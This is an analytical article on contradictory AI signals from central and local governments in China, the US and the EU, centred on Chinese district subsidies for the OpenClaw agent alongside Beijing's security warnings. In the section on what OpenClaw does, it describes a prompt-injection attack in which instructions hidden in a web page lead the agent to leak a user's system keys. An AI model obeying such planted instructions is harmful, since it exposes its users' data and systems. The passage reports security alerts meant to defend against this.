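# Contradictory signals from central and local authorities on the adoption and restriction of AI

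## The levels of government that decide on AI

Contradictory signals on artificial intelligence (AI) arise when governments at different levels push the same companies or users in opposite directions. A ministry in the capital may warn against a product while a city offers grants to the firms that build on it. China, the United States and the European Union (EU) all have some version of this problem, though they divide power in very different ways. The central authorities are the party and state bodies in Beijing, the federal government in Washington and the EU institutions. The lower authorities are Chinese provinces, cities and districts; American states and cities; and the EU's 27 member states, which, unlike the others, are sovereign countries.

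### What governments are regulating

Most AI law distinguishes between a model and a system. The model is the trained program, and the system is the product a company builds around it. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the online text of the definitions in the EU's AI Act of 2024, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that companies can build into many different products. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, lists OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples.

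Frontier models are the most capable general models of their time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators usually regulate models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of such laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, American state bills often set this threshold high and combine it with a test of cost or revenue. The EU's threshold is lower, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models that pose a risk to society at large. A developer may therefore fall under European rules for a model that no American state covers.

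An AI agent carries out tasks by itself on a computer or network, instead of only answering questions. OpenClaw, an agent that became a craze in China in early 2026, can move around its user's device to send emails, watch flight prices and find doctor's appointments, according to the news site Domino Theory.

The developer is the organisation that builds an AI system, and the deployer is the one that uses it. For example, a software company that writes a credit-scoring program is a developer, and a bank that uses the program to score its customers is a deployer. The AI Act calls the developer a "provider", a term that also covers a company that has someone else build a system and then sells it under its own name. People who use AI for private purposes are not deployers under the Act.

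A risky capability is an ability that can cause serious harm if someone misuses it or if nobody controls it. One example in CSIS's comparison is Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic put out in a restricted release in April 2026. Mythos can find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself across the major operating systems. The same list of vulnerabilities can help a software maker repair its product or an intruder break in. The American state bills on frontier models all cover such cyberattacks, as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and serious crimes that a system commits with minimal human control.

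If a city approves an AI agent that can break into computers, it may put people on another continent at risk, and they have no vote in that city and no official there to complain to. An unsafe bridge, by contrast, mostly harms the city that approved it. Whether the approving government is accountable to the people at risk therefore matters more when the harm can spread further.

### China

China is a unitary state, so the centre can take back any power that local governments hold. Article 3 of the National People's Congress' *Constitution of the People's Republic of China* (1982) describes the division of labour as "fully leveraging local initiative and motivation under unified central leadership". Later articles make clear that central leadership prevails. Every local government reports to the level directly above it and is subordinate to the State Council, the country's cabinet, which can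 change or revoke any local decision it finds inappropriate. Provinces may pass local regulations only if these do not conflict with national law.

Those levels are many. Asia Society's *Provincial Leaders* (2024) counts 31 province-level divisions on the mainland, 333 prefecture-level ones below them, 2,852 at county level, where most city districts sit, and 39,862 townships. An instruction from Beijing may thus pass through a province and a city before a district official acts on it, and officials at each step interpret it and adapt it to local conditions. The Communist Party holds the chain together through appointments. In a province the party secretary outranks the governor, and the Party's Central Organization Department in Beijing must approve both of them, together with every other official of deputy ministerial rank or above. (How the promotion system shapes what local officials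 do about AI is a large subject of its own.)

Local governments, however, do most of the spending. Chen (2025), in *China to Lift Share of Central Gov't Spending in New Five-Year Plan*, puts the central government's share of general public budget expenditure at around 14 percent over the past decade. Chen cites a former Chinese finance minister's figure of 61 percent for the average national government share in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Official recommendations for the five-year plan that starts in 2026 call for a larger central share.

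Chinese localities receive only about half of national budget revenue and cover the rest of their spending with transfers from Beijing and debt. They cannot raise taxes on their own authority. Batson (2023) explains in *The fiscal consequences of a unitary state* that the centre decides how much of the tax from their area they keep and how much they get back as transfers, so all of it is ultimately central money.

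Local governments have mainly used land to get around this constraint. The state owns urban land, but local governments supply it to developers and factories and have relied on the proceeds for part of their income. That income is now shrinking, according to BOFIT's *Weekly Review 12/2026* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies. A district that wants growth can still offer land, and MacroPolo's *Powerful Provinces* (2019) lists subsidies and infrastructure as its other usual means.

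China's central and local governments have fairly stable roles in AI policy. Lu Xu, a specialist in Chinese law at Lancaster University, told Domino Theory that the central government sets the strategic direction and the legal, ethical and political limits, and leaves local governments room to encourage AI development and adoption within those limits. National rules tend to rise in legal rank in stages. A ministry-level body acts first, as the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, did when it issued interim measures on generative AI after ChatGPT appeared. The State Council can follow with a higher-ranking regulation, and the National People's Congress with a full law. By early 2026, the Congress had not passed a law covering AI as a whole.

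### The United States

In the United States, the federal government has only the powers that the Constitution gives it, and the Tenth Amendment reserves the rest to the states or the people. Within the federal government's powers, however, the Supremacy Clause, which Justia's *Supremacy Clause Versus the Tenth Amendment* reproduces, makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". Judges in every state must apply it over their own state's constitution and statutes.

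The states keep the "police power", the general authority to legislate for the public's health, safety and welfare. Ordinary consumer protection law is based on this authority, and a state can use it to regulate AI without any special grant of power. American cities act under powers that their states give them.

The reach of federal power in this area has changed a good deal. The Constitution Annotated's *Tenth Amendment* (2022), part of the official commentary on the US Constitution, traces this change through two Supreme Court cases. In 1918 the Court struck down a federal ban on interstate trade in goods made by child labour because it thought the matter belonged to the states. In 1941 it overruled that decision and accepted a broad federal power over commerce between states. AI products are usually sold across state lines, so there is little doubt that Congress could regulate them.

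Since a 1992 decision, the Supreme Court has held that Congress may not "commandeer" the states, meaning that it cannot compel them to enact or enforce a federal regulatory programme. Congress could displace a Californian AI law with a federal one (known as preemption), but it could not order Californian officials to enforce the federal law.

The book chapter *The Police Power and Federalism* stresses that the federal government largely decides whether to displace state law. State law generally stands until Congress displaces it. CSIS notes that California, New York and Illinois have approved laws on frontier models in the absence of a federal framework. States also decide how their own agencies use AI. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 called for preempting certain state AI laws but did not change that authority, according to Policing Project's *Unpacking the New Federal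 AI Policy*.

### The European Union

Of the three, the EU has the strongest form of central law and the fewest officials to apply it. Under Article 288 of the consolidated treaty text (European Union, 2012), a directive binds each member state to a result but leaves the method to national authorities. A regulation binds in its entirety and applies directly in every member state, without a national law to implement it. DNB, the Dutch central bank, explains in its guidance on EU rules that a regulation takes precedence over national law and that a member state may not rewrite it as a law of its own.

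The AI Act is a regulation with what Marcelin calls a hybrid model of enforcement. National authorities enforce the rules for AI systems, including the "high-risk" ones that help decide matters such as jobs, credit or school places. The Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, through its AI Office. Researchers whom Marcelin cites consider the national authorities' role dominant and expect uneven enforcement as a result.

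The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, moved some of the work to the centre. According to the law firm Cooley, the AI Office now has sole charge of an AI system that runs on a general-purpose model if the same company or corporate group developed both. National authorities keep the lead in law enforcement, border management, the courts and finance.

Member states also keep some power to make policy. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) still leaves national security to them and exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. Member states may also pass laws that protect workers better than the Act does when employers use AI. Outside such exceptions, a member state cannot lawfully opt out of the Act, although it can be slow to set up the bodies that enforce it.

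### The instruments

Statutes are only one way a government can change what companies do with AI. The table gives one current example of each main instrument.

| Instrument | How it works | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Makes a product or a use unlawful | Since 2 December 2026 the EU has forbidden apps that produce sexual images of real people without their consent | Cooley |
| Licence or prior check | Requires approval before sale or use | In the EU, independent bodies that national authorities designate assess high-risk systems before they reach the market | Marcelin |
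| Subsidy | Lowers the cost of doing what the government wants | Chinese local governments plan cheap offices and startup grants around OpenClaw | Domino Theory |
| Public purchasing | Sets terms for anyone who sells to the state | US states can set procurement standards for AI that their police forces use | Policing Project |
| Funding condition | Ties money for a lower authority to its policies | A White House plan of July 2025 recommends limiting AI funding for states with "onerous" AI rules | CSIS |
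| Lawsuit | Asks a court to strike down a rule or punish a breach | The executive order of December 2025 creates a federal task force to challenge state AI laws | CSIS |
| Warning | Tells firms or users what officials want them to avoid | Chinese regulators issue advisories on privacy breaches and financial losses from AI agents | Domino Theory |

Authorities at every level can subsidise AI, buy it and warn about it. Most can also ban or license some of it, within the limits set by the level above. Only higher authorities can attach conditions to the funding that lower ones need. In the United States and the EU, courts settle lawsuits between levels of government over who had the power to act. In China, the State Council can revoke a local decision without going to court.

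Subsidies and warnings can have much the same effect as statutes, even though nobody breaks the law by ignoring them. A founder who could set up in any of several Chinese cities has an obvious reason to choose the one that pays part of the rent, and to build on the product it subsidizes. The OpenClaw offers in the table were still plans when Domino Theory described them, so they are evidence of what local governments were trying to achieve rather than of how many founders moved.

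The clearest case of a warning concerns the chips that run AI. In the summer of 2025 Washington reversed an effective ban on selling Nvidia's H20 processor to China. Chinese authorities then sent companies notices discouraging its use, most strongly for government and national security work, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). A month later the Cyberspace Administration went further with another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) describes an unpublished instruction to Alibaba and other firms, several of which had expected to buy tens of thousands of the chips, to stop testing them and cancel their orders. The same regulator writes China's rules for generative AI services, so a company like Alibaba would have risked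 much more than its chip supply by ignoring the instruction.

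## What counts as a contradictory signal

Alibaba had to weigh the wishes of two national governments over Nvidia's chips, but neither Washington nor Beijing is above the other. Contradictory signals come from different levels of one political system, such as a ministry and a city. Four conditions have to hold together:

1. Both authorities address the same actor, whether that is a company, a public body or a person.
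2. They address the same act, such as installing an agent on office computers. Two rules about one product can concern quite different acts.
3. Both positions are in effect when the actor has to decide.
4. Responding fully to one authority defeats the purpose of the other.

The last condition refers to purposes because many signals are not commands. If a district offers a firm money to use an AI agent and another authority warns against using it, the firm can obey both by doing nothing, since nobody has to accept a grant. But the district would not achieve its purpose. A difference in strictness alone does not make two signals contradictory. If federal law required one safety test and a state required two, a developer that ran both tests would satisfy both governments, unless Congress had meant one test to be the maximum.

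### Four forms

When central and local authorities impose conflicting duties, anyone bound by both must break one rule to follow the other. Suppose a state required a developer to publish how well its model can attack computer networks, and a federal order required it to keep those results secret. Such conflicts seldom last, because a court, or in China the State Council, can remove one of the duties.

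When one authority rewards the adoption of an AI system and another restricts it, the actor is still free to choose but has incentives both ways. The main candidate for this kind of contradiction is China's subsidies for OpenClaw alongside the central government's warnings about it. A firm would find these hard to compare, because it knows how much a grant is worth but can only guess the consequences of ignoring a warning.

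Conflicts between permission and prohibition also occur outside AI. During the 2010s, several American states licensed shops to sell cannabis, which federal law prohibited. How serious such a conflict is depends on why the permission exists. A city's ban on a product matters little to a ministry that merely had no objection to it, but it defeats the purpose of a law that a legislature passed so that companies could sell the product everywhere.

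Finally, an authority at one level may leave a rule from another level unenforced. In 1955 the US Supreme Court called for an end to racial segregation in public schools "with all deliberate speed", and many southern states used that vague phrase to delay compliance for years. The rule remained valid, but people who wanted to ignore it had good reason to think they could.

### What only looks like a contradiction

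Governments often promote AI in business while restricting it in their own offices. These policies do not contradict each other, because they apply to different actors with different risks. An AI agent that leaks a startup's files mainly hurts the startup and its customers, whereas one that leaks a ministry's files may hurt the country.

In a planned experiment, the central authority lets some localities try a policy before it makes a national rule. A firm that takes up the local offer gives the centre the information it wanted, without defeating the purpose of either authority. Outsiders can easily recognise such an experiment if the permission is in writing, but tacit permission is hard to tell from indecision. The advisory firm China Policy's briefing *China's OpenClaw boom* describes the central authorities as apparently tolerating local trials of OpenClaw while remaining cautious about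 cybersecurity.

Time lags also produce mismatches, because a local government may need months to adjust to a new national position. *China's OpenClaw push* (Cheng, 2026) dates the first district's draft subsidies to 7 March 2026, four days before a vulnerability database affiliated with a central ministry issued its guidance on OpenClaw. The district could not have taken that guidance into account. But according to the cybersecurity news site teiss, regulators and state media had already raised security concerns, so delay explains only part of the mismatch.

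Agencies at the same level can also disagree. According to China Policy's briefing, a state-backed national computing platform offered OpenClaw users two weeks of free computing while the vulnerability database was publishing advice on OpenClaw's risks. A firm may find this just as confusing as a clash between a district and Beijing, but the remedy is different. For example, an American president can order two federal agencies to agree but has no such power over a state.

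An authority may change its position, as the US government did when it reversed its effective ban on selling the H20 chip to China. The change can be expensive for companies that planned around the old position, but they know which one to follow because the new position replaces the old.

### Three hard cases

Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, pays firms to use OpenClaw, while central authorities want state-owned enterprises to keep it off their machines. Cygnus (2026), in *Beijing curbs OpenClaw AI use in state firms amid data security fears*, describes a warning to those enterprises, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s platform economy is an AI deployment engine* calls it a ban. Either way, the district's best-known grants go to "one-person companies", which Fortune (2026) describes as firms whose founder is the only shareholder, so they do not reach state-owned enterprises.

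Longgang also offers companies up to 2 million yuan a year if they buy or build agents based on OpenClaw, according to KrASIA's *OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China's local governments*. If a state-owned company may claim that money, it receives both signals, but the act being subsidized may differ from the one being warned against. The warning Cygnus describes was about official systems, and a state-owned company could build an agent for its customers without installing one on its office computers.

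A private company in Longgang is harder to classify. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that China's cyber emergency response team wrote a usage guide for companies and developers as well as ordinary users. The company therefore receives both signals about the same act. But the guide explains how to use OpenClaw more safely, so a company can follow it and still collect the subsidy. The two responses undermine each other only if officials in Beijing wanted fewer companies to use the agent at all.

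In the American case, a state law on frontier models is in force and the president calls it harmful. His criticism doesn't change the developer's duties under that law, so a developer that complies defies no federal instruction. The two governments are plainly in conflict, but they have not yet sent the developer contradictory signals. *Policy Conflict Framework*, an essay in the journal *Policy Sciences*, defines an episode of conflict partly by whether opponents hold divergent positions, feel threatened by each other's positions and are unwilling to compromise. A president and a governor can meet those criteria while the developer has only one instruction to follow. Two offices can also send a firm contradictory signals without quarrelling or even knowing about each other.

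The American case would change if Washington gave developers something to respond to, such as a federal law permitting what the state prohibits. A federal contract that a developer could win only by dropping a practice the state requires might also change it.

In the European case, a member state has named no authority to enforce the AI Act. Companies there still have duties under the Act, so the EU rule and the state's inaction concern the same actor and the same conduct, and also the same period if the duties already apply. But the state may not have signalled anything. It may lack staff, for example, and a company that takes the delay for permission may be wrong. An omission is best counted as a signal only if the government had a duty to act, the deadline has passed and companies can reasonably expect to ignore the rule without consequences. By that standard, a delay of several years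 leaves the rule unenforced and counts as a signal, while a delay of a few weeks is only a time lag.

### Ambiguity and conflict

Political scientists have long studied how policies change between the capital and the officials who carry them out. By the 1990s they had split into a top-down school and a bottom-up school. Matland (1995), in *Synthesizing the Implementation Literature*, tried to reconcile the two by sorting policies by how ambiguous they are and how much conflict surrounds them. A policy can be ambiguous about its goals or about the means of reaching them. Conflict arises when organisations that see a policy as relevant to their interests hold incompatible views of it.

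The two dimensions give four types of implementation. The table's predictions follow the summary in *A qualitative exploration of pharmacovigilance policy implementation in Jordan, Oman, and Kuwait* (Garashi, Steinke and Schafheutle, 2021). The examples come from *Understanding the implementation of evidence-informed policies and practices from a policy perspective*, a review of health policy research.

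| Ambiguity | Conflict | Type | What the model predicts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Administrative | The centre has the information, resources and sanctions it needs, and results are much the same everywhere | Eradication of smallpox |
| Low | High | Political | The more powerful side decides the outcome; compliance is not automatic but is fairly easy to monitor | Public transit |
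| High | Low | Experimental | Results depend on which local actors take part, and vary from place to place | Head Start, an American programme for young children |
| High | High | Symbolic | The strength of local coalitions decides, and results again vary | Youth employment agencies |

Matland did not regard ambiguity as a defect in itself, since a vague goal can win support that a precise one would lose. The same policy can also be clear to some readers and ambiguous to others. Garashi and colleagues interviewed 56 people who monitored the safety of medicines. In Kuwait, all the officials at the national centre found the policy clear, while many people in the drug industry did not. Central officials may likewise believe that they have set clear limits on AI agents when the companies concerned cannot tell what those limits are.

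The model fits American state laws on frontier AI well. Their main requirements are fairly definite and the opposition is strong, so the model predicts a contest of power, and the lawsuits and funding threats from Washington match that prediction. China's "AI plus" initiative, which urges every sector to adopt AI, looks more like the experimental type, with a popular goal and the means left open, so local policies should vary. Yet Cheng counted six districts that published draft OpenClaw subsidies within a week, and found their tools nearly identical: free deployment, subsidised computing and programmes for one-person companies. The results may still diverge as districts spend the money, but the drafts showed little of the local variety that the model predicts.

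A more basic difficulty is that Matland's model follows one policy down to the people who carry it out, whereas a contradictory signal involves two. A district's subsidy and a ministry's security guidance can each be clear and popular with everyone who administers it. Each would then count as easy administrative implementation, and the conflict would appear only at the company that received both. Treating them as parts of a single, badly designed AI policy assumes a common author, and whether there is one is often in dispute.

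AI policy also moves quickly between the types. OpenClaw's developer released it as open-source software in November 2025, and it became a craze in China in March 2026. In early May, three central bodies issued joint opinions on AI agents that described nineteen uses for them. Matland treated ambiguity and conflict as matters of degree, so a policy can shift within the model, but the model does not explain what causes the shift.

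### Fragmented authority in China

A second theory, "fragmented authoritarianism", is specific to China. Lieberthal and Oksenberg helped develop it in *Policy Making in China* (1988). Lieberthal restated it and examined its limits in the introduction to Lieberthal and Lampton's *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China* (1992).

Lieberthal's central claim is that, below the very top leadership, authority in China is split among bodies that cannot command one another. A ministry and a province have the same rank, so a large project may need the consent of several ministries and provinces. The economic reforms that began in the late 1970s deepened these splits. Many localities gained money outside the central budget, which made them less sensitive to demands from above. Leaders also became less likely to punish officials for backing proposals that lost, and officials argued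 harder for their own projects. The result was bargaining, by which Lieberthal means negotiation over resources between units that can block each other.

Lieberthal expected bargaining where tangible resources were at stake, the parties needed each other and the rules were unclear. He also expected local officials to ignore or work around vague or inconsistent central decisions. Melanie Manion, writing in the same volume about a policy for retiring officials, found that administrators treated flexible or ambivalent policies as no policy at all. If Beijing promotes AI agents and warns about them in the same month, districts will probably act on whichever part suits them.

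The theory is limited as a guide to AI because its evidence came overwhelmingly from economic bureaucracies. Chapters on education, personnel and the military reported much less bargaining, and no scholar had enough access to the civilian security services or local party secretaries to give a good account of them. In AI policy, grants and computing power are economic matters, while cybersecurity and content control also involve the security and propaganda authorities. One can reasonably infer that districts have room to manoeuvre over subsidies, but the theory gives little basis for judging how much they have over security rules.

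The theory also describes the wrong level of government. Lieberthal found the worst fragmentation between the ministries and the provinces, and found power highly concentrated below the provinces, where Longgang and the other districts are. The theory also grew out of large investment projects, which needed many approvals. Here there is little to bargain over, because a district can pay a startup's rent without any ministry's approval and the State Council can revoke that decision without the district's consent.

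The theory also does not apply well outside China. Lieberthal said that the parts of the Chinese state lacked the legitimate autonomy found in pluralist systems. American states and EU member states have that autonomy, so explaining why they disagree with the centre requires no special theory.

### Contradiction or coordination

Someone could accept all the facts about OpenClaw and still deny that Chinese authorities are contradicting each other. They could argue that the central government sets limits, local governments fund growth within them, and foreigners mistake two parts of one policy for a dispute. This argument matters because the definition of a contradictory signal depends on what each authority is trying to achieve, which is seldom public in China.

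There is good evidence that China has usually promoted industries through local money alongside central rules. *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies*, from SCCEI, a research centre at Stanford University, covers nearly all public documents on Chinese industrial policy from 2000 to 2022. Local governments issued 80 percent of the policies and the central government 13 percent. The central government mainly set the agenda, and 40 percent of its policies used regulatory tools. Its influence over local priorities has grown since 2013. Longgang's draft cited a recent central government report, and officials presented the draft as part of an "AI plus" plan, according to teiss. The Council on Foreign Relations sees a "coordinated regulatory apparatus" and points to the joint opinions of May 2026, which encourage companies to deploy agents safely.

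Much of this evidence fits either reading. A district that wants to spend money on AI has reason to cite a central plan, even if no one in Beijing has approved the details. The May opinions came two months after the first subsidies, so they could be the next step in a plan or a late response to events. Six similar drafts in one week could reflect a common instruction, though Cheng sees them as a race between rivals, who can easily copy one another. SCCEI's percentages show who issues policies and with what tools, but not whether the policies agree.

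Coordination is the simpler explanation for grants to one-person companies alongside a ban for state-owned enterprises, since the two measures apply to largely different firms. It is unclear whether coordination also explains why some private companies receive both subsidies and warnings. A central document from before March 2026 authorising the districts' trials would be strong evidence that it does, while an order to a district to withdraw or rewrite its offer would be evidence that it does not. Inaction from Beijing would settle little, because officials may leave a subsidy alone out of approval or inattention.

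The terms of the grants would be better evidence of a contradiction. If a district pays only companies that follow the central government's security guidance, a company can satisfy both levels of government at once. If it pays for each installation regardless of how the agent is set up, the company earns more by being careless. Researchers could compare companies that took the money with similar ones that did not, and check which had limited the agent's access to their networks.

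The sceptic has a much weaker case in the United States and the EU, where disputes between levels of government often go to court. When a federal task force sues to strike down a state's AI law, the disagreement is on the public record.

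## Local subsidies and central warnings for AI agents in China

The evidence on the Chinese dispute over OpenClaw consists of district drafts, security alerts and unpublished notices, most of them from March 2026. The dispute never reached a court. Beijing had been calling for wider use of AI agents since the summer of 2025, and it issued its first warning a month before the first local subsidy.

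### What OpenClaw does on a computer

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger wrote OpenClaw, an AI agent that connects a language model to a user's chat apps, so that the user can type a request in WeChat and the agent carries it out, according to Longgang Media Convergence Group's *Longgang helps global AI developers launch at 'zero cost'* (2026). OpenClaw needs far more access than a chatbot. It has system-level privileges, which let it run operating-system commands, open files and control the browser, according to a risk guide by AIIA (2026), a Chinese industry alliance.

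Security experts worry about the agent's combined ability to see private data, read material written by strangers and send messages to the outside. One researcher called this combination a "lethal trifecta", according to a Bloomberg report published by The Star as *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). An attacker can hide instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page during a harmless task may follow them and leak the keys to the user's system. China's national emergency response team for computer networks described this attack in an alert covered in Yicai Global's *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw*. The team also warned that, even without an attacker, the agent can misunderstand its owner and delete important files.

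OpenClaw's default settings increased the security risk. On 13 March a cybersecurity centre under the Ministry of Public Security warned that, by default, OpenClaw accepted connections from any outside address, required no login and stored keys and chat records as plain text. Huanqiu's *极易成为网络攻击重点目标 “养龙虾”要警惕这五类安全风险* (2026) reproduces the alert in Chinese. The centre counted 258 vulnerabilities disclosed to date and cited an analysis of 3,016 OpenClaw plug-ins from the ClawHub marketplace, which found malicious code in 336 of them.

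This alert is the official source for the often repeated figure of 23,000 exposed installations in China. *China's cybersecurity agency issues warning on AI agent OpenClaw* (Zhao, 2026) reports that the centre found more than 200,000 active OpenClaw "internet assets" worldwide, about 23,000 of them in China. The Chinese text puts the rate of public exposure at 85 percent. The 23,000 are therefore installations the centre could detect online, and not all of them were necessarily open to attack. The count probably omits copies running behind a firewall. *OpenClaw in the Wild* (Censys, 2026), by an internet-scanning company, reports more than 21,000 publicly exposed installations worldwide on 31 January, with China second to the United States. The two counts may use different definitions, so comparing them is a poor way to measure growth.

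### The district packages

On 6 March nearly 1,000 people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen, where its engineers installed the AI agent OpenClaw on their laptops, according to Fortune. The next day the city's Longgang district published ten draft measures to support OpenClaw and the people who build on it.

Longgang District's draft measures, *深圳市龙岗区支持OpenClaw&OPC发展的若干措施（征求意见稿）*, would give companies that buy or build agents a yearly subsidy in the form of vouchers. A voucher would cover up to 40 percent of a project's cost, so a company would have to spend at least 5 million yuan to receive the maximum of 2 million (about US$290,000). Programmers who contribute important code or publish add-ons for local industries could also receive up to 2 million yuan.

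Other measures are for one-person companies. In Longgang, a founder who joined an approved community would get three months of free computing power, up to two months of free lodging and up to 18 months of cheap office space. The district's largest sum, 10 million yuan, is an equity investment in promising early-stage projects. Unlike a grant, it gives the investing fund a stake in the company.

Other places soon followed. The table draws on Huanqiu's *多地宣布下场“养龙虾”*, a round-up of the local drafts. Wuxi's date comes from Caixin Global (2026), and the information on Qixia comes from gmt8press' *Nanjing Qixia District and Jiangning District issue "Raise Crayfish" policy* (2026).

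| Place | Date | Main offers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wuxi High-tech Zone | 9 March | Up to 5 million yuan for key technologies such as robots and automated quality inspection; up to three years of free office space for startups | Huanqiu, Caixin Global |
| Changshu | By 11 March | Up to 3 million yuan for platforms that install the agent for free; 30 percent of the cost of projects for manufacturers, up to 1 million yuan a year | Huanqiu |
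| Hefei High-tech Zone | By 11 March | Up to 10 million yuan, including computing vouchers and equity | Huanqiu, Cheng |
| Qixia, Nanjing | 11 March | Free installation; free computing and help with model fees for members of its one-person company community | gmt8press |

Xiaoshan, a district of Hangzhou, is the last of the six that Cheng counted. Longhua, another Shenzhen district, published a draft policy on 10 March that covered AI agents in general and included support of up to 20 million yuan for key projects, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Longhua unveils draft policy to accelerate AI agent industry* (2026).

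All six packages in Cheng's count were drafts. Longgang took public comments until 6 April, according to The Standard's *China's Shenzhen backs OpenClaw AI with subsidies despite Beijing's security concerns*, and its draft leaves the starting date blank. No adopted version or list of companies that received money has come to light, so the sums are best read as offers. But engineers from the startup Moonshot AI did install the agent free of charge for people who attended an OpenClaw conference that Longgang held with the company on 14 March, according to KrASIA.

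The drafts differ in the conditions they attach to subsidies. Longgang's ten measures contain no security condition, and the size of a voucher depends on what the company spends. Wuxi's draft requires anyone deploying OpenClaw to pass a certification of compatibility with domestic technology. Cloud platforms that offer the agent would have to give it as few permissions as possible and block its access to sensitive folders. Changshu planned to support a service that checks add-ons for security. Wuxi's terms therefore reinforce the central warnings, while Longgang's give companies no financial reason to follow them. Cheng argues that districts used to compete for firms and jobs and now compete to host the most running agents. If so, they have little reason to turn away careless users.

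### The central warnings

The National Vulnerability Database, run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, published its first notice on OpenClaw on 5 February. According to CGTN (2026), it urged organisations and users to review the agent's permissions and close unnecessary public access. Longgang's officials had a month to consider the notice before they published their draft, so a time lag between Beijing and the districts cannot explain the mismatch.

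The ministry issued another alert on 8 March. EyeShenzhen (2026), a local news site, covered it in the same article as Longgang's subsidies. More warnings followed that month, including the database's guidance of 11 March and guidelines that Cui (2026) describes. The central bank separately warned about AI in finance, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*.

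| Central measure (2026) | Addressed to | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Notices from the industry ministry and its database, 5 February, 8 March and 11 March | Organisations and users in general | Advice |
| Emergency response team's alert, 10 March | Institutions and individual users | Advice |
| Alert from the centre under the Ministry of Public Security, 13 March | Organisations and users in general | Advice |
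| Guidelines from the emergency response team and an industry association, 22 March | Individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers | Advice |
| Central bank's warning, March | Financial sector | Warning from a regulator, not a ban |
| Notices to state bodies, reported on 11 March | Government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks | Internal instructions; some ban the agent and others require approval |

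None of the public alerts banned OpenClaw or set a penalty for using it. They told people to install updates, require a login, keep the agent off the public internet and limit the commands it could run. China's general cybersecurity and data laws still applied, so a company that leaked customer records through a badly configured agent could be held liable.

The notices to state bodies were stricter, but they are known only through people who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously. The Star reported that some employees of state banks and government agencies could not install OpenClaw on office computers, or on personal phones connected to the company's network. One source said that the ban extended to the families of military personnel. Other notices required only prior approval. Several recipients had to report existing installations for security checks and possible removal. Some accounts describe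 a ban and others a warning because different organisations received different instructions. Employees who ignored these instructions would be disobeying their employer, whether or not any law forbade the software.

### Beijing's own targets

The State Council's opinions on the "AI plus" initiative, published in August 2025, set a target of more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 for AI agents, new smart devices and similar applications. Xinhua's *AI agents clock in at Chinese farms, factories, firms* (2026) notes that the target for 2030 is more than 90 percent. The targets don't define adoption, so a factory with eighty agents and an office worker with a new phone might both qualify.

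Central bodies also promoted agents more directly. The national policy on AI in manufacturing stresses agents as well as models that generate text or images, according to CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*. In March 2026, the state-backed computing platform that offered OpenClaw users two free weeks gave each of them 10 million tokens, the units of text that models process and providers charge for, China Policy reports. An October 2025 guide for government offices encouraged them to use AI for paperwork and forecasting but warned against adopting models indiscriminately, and it urged lower-level offices to use the same systems as their superiors, according to CSET's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application*.

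Longgang's draft cites both "AI plus" and a Shenzhen city plan for one-person companies, so district officials could accurately say they were carrying out policy from both Beijing and the city. The national target is for broad adoption, while the alerts concern one program's weaknesses, so a district has to decide how much risk to accept in pursuing the target.

### Who received both signals

The conflict was mild for private companies, which could follow the central security advice and still apply for a voucher. Unless the district adopted the vouchers, they also don't meet the condition that both signals be in effect at the same time.

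Chinese versions of the agent made it somewhat easier to satisfy both sides. Tencent, Huawei, Moonshot and others released products that run on language models made in China and process data on domestic servers or the user's machine. KrASIA expects this to address many of Beijing's concerns about data security. But agents running on these models can still delete files or follow instructions hidden in web pages.

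State-owned enterprises had a more serious problem, because Longgang's draft offers vouchers to "enterprises" without excluding state-owned ones. If the vouchers took effect while a notice banned OpenClaw from such a company's office computers, a project to install it there would meet all four conditions. Employees would have no subsidy to weigh against the ban, since the money would go to the company, but they would be held responsible for breaking it.

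The contradiction was most direct for local officials. Longgang's draft offers up to 1 million yuan for outstanding OpenClaw projects in fields including "smart government", while central authorities were issuing notices against installing the software in government agencies. A research centre under Shenzhen's health commission held an OpenClaw training session in early March, The Standard reports. Futian, another Shenzhen district, introduced an AI "digital employee" nicknamed Government Lobster. It runs on the government's external network and relies on existing cloud security, according to Shenzhen Government Online.

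The bans may have been narrower than they first appeared. AIIA's April guide describes pilots of OpenClaw in finance, manufacturing and government that used private installations, isolated internal networks and minimal permissions. The March notices targeted two of those three sectors. Either the organisations obtained the approval that some notices required, or officials understood the bans to cover only uncontrolled installations. In both cases an official could use the agent without defying Beijing, but only with technical staff to isolate it, which a small district office may not have.

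### New rules from April to December 2026

Beijing responded mainly with standards and guidance for using agents. A national standards committee consulted on a security guide for OpenClaw-type agents from 31 March to 15 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity standard practice guidelines for deployment and use of openclaw-type intelligent agents* (2026). According to its *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team issued advisory on secure deployment* (2026), the emergency response team published another advisory on safe deployment two days after the consultation closed.

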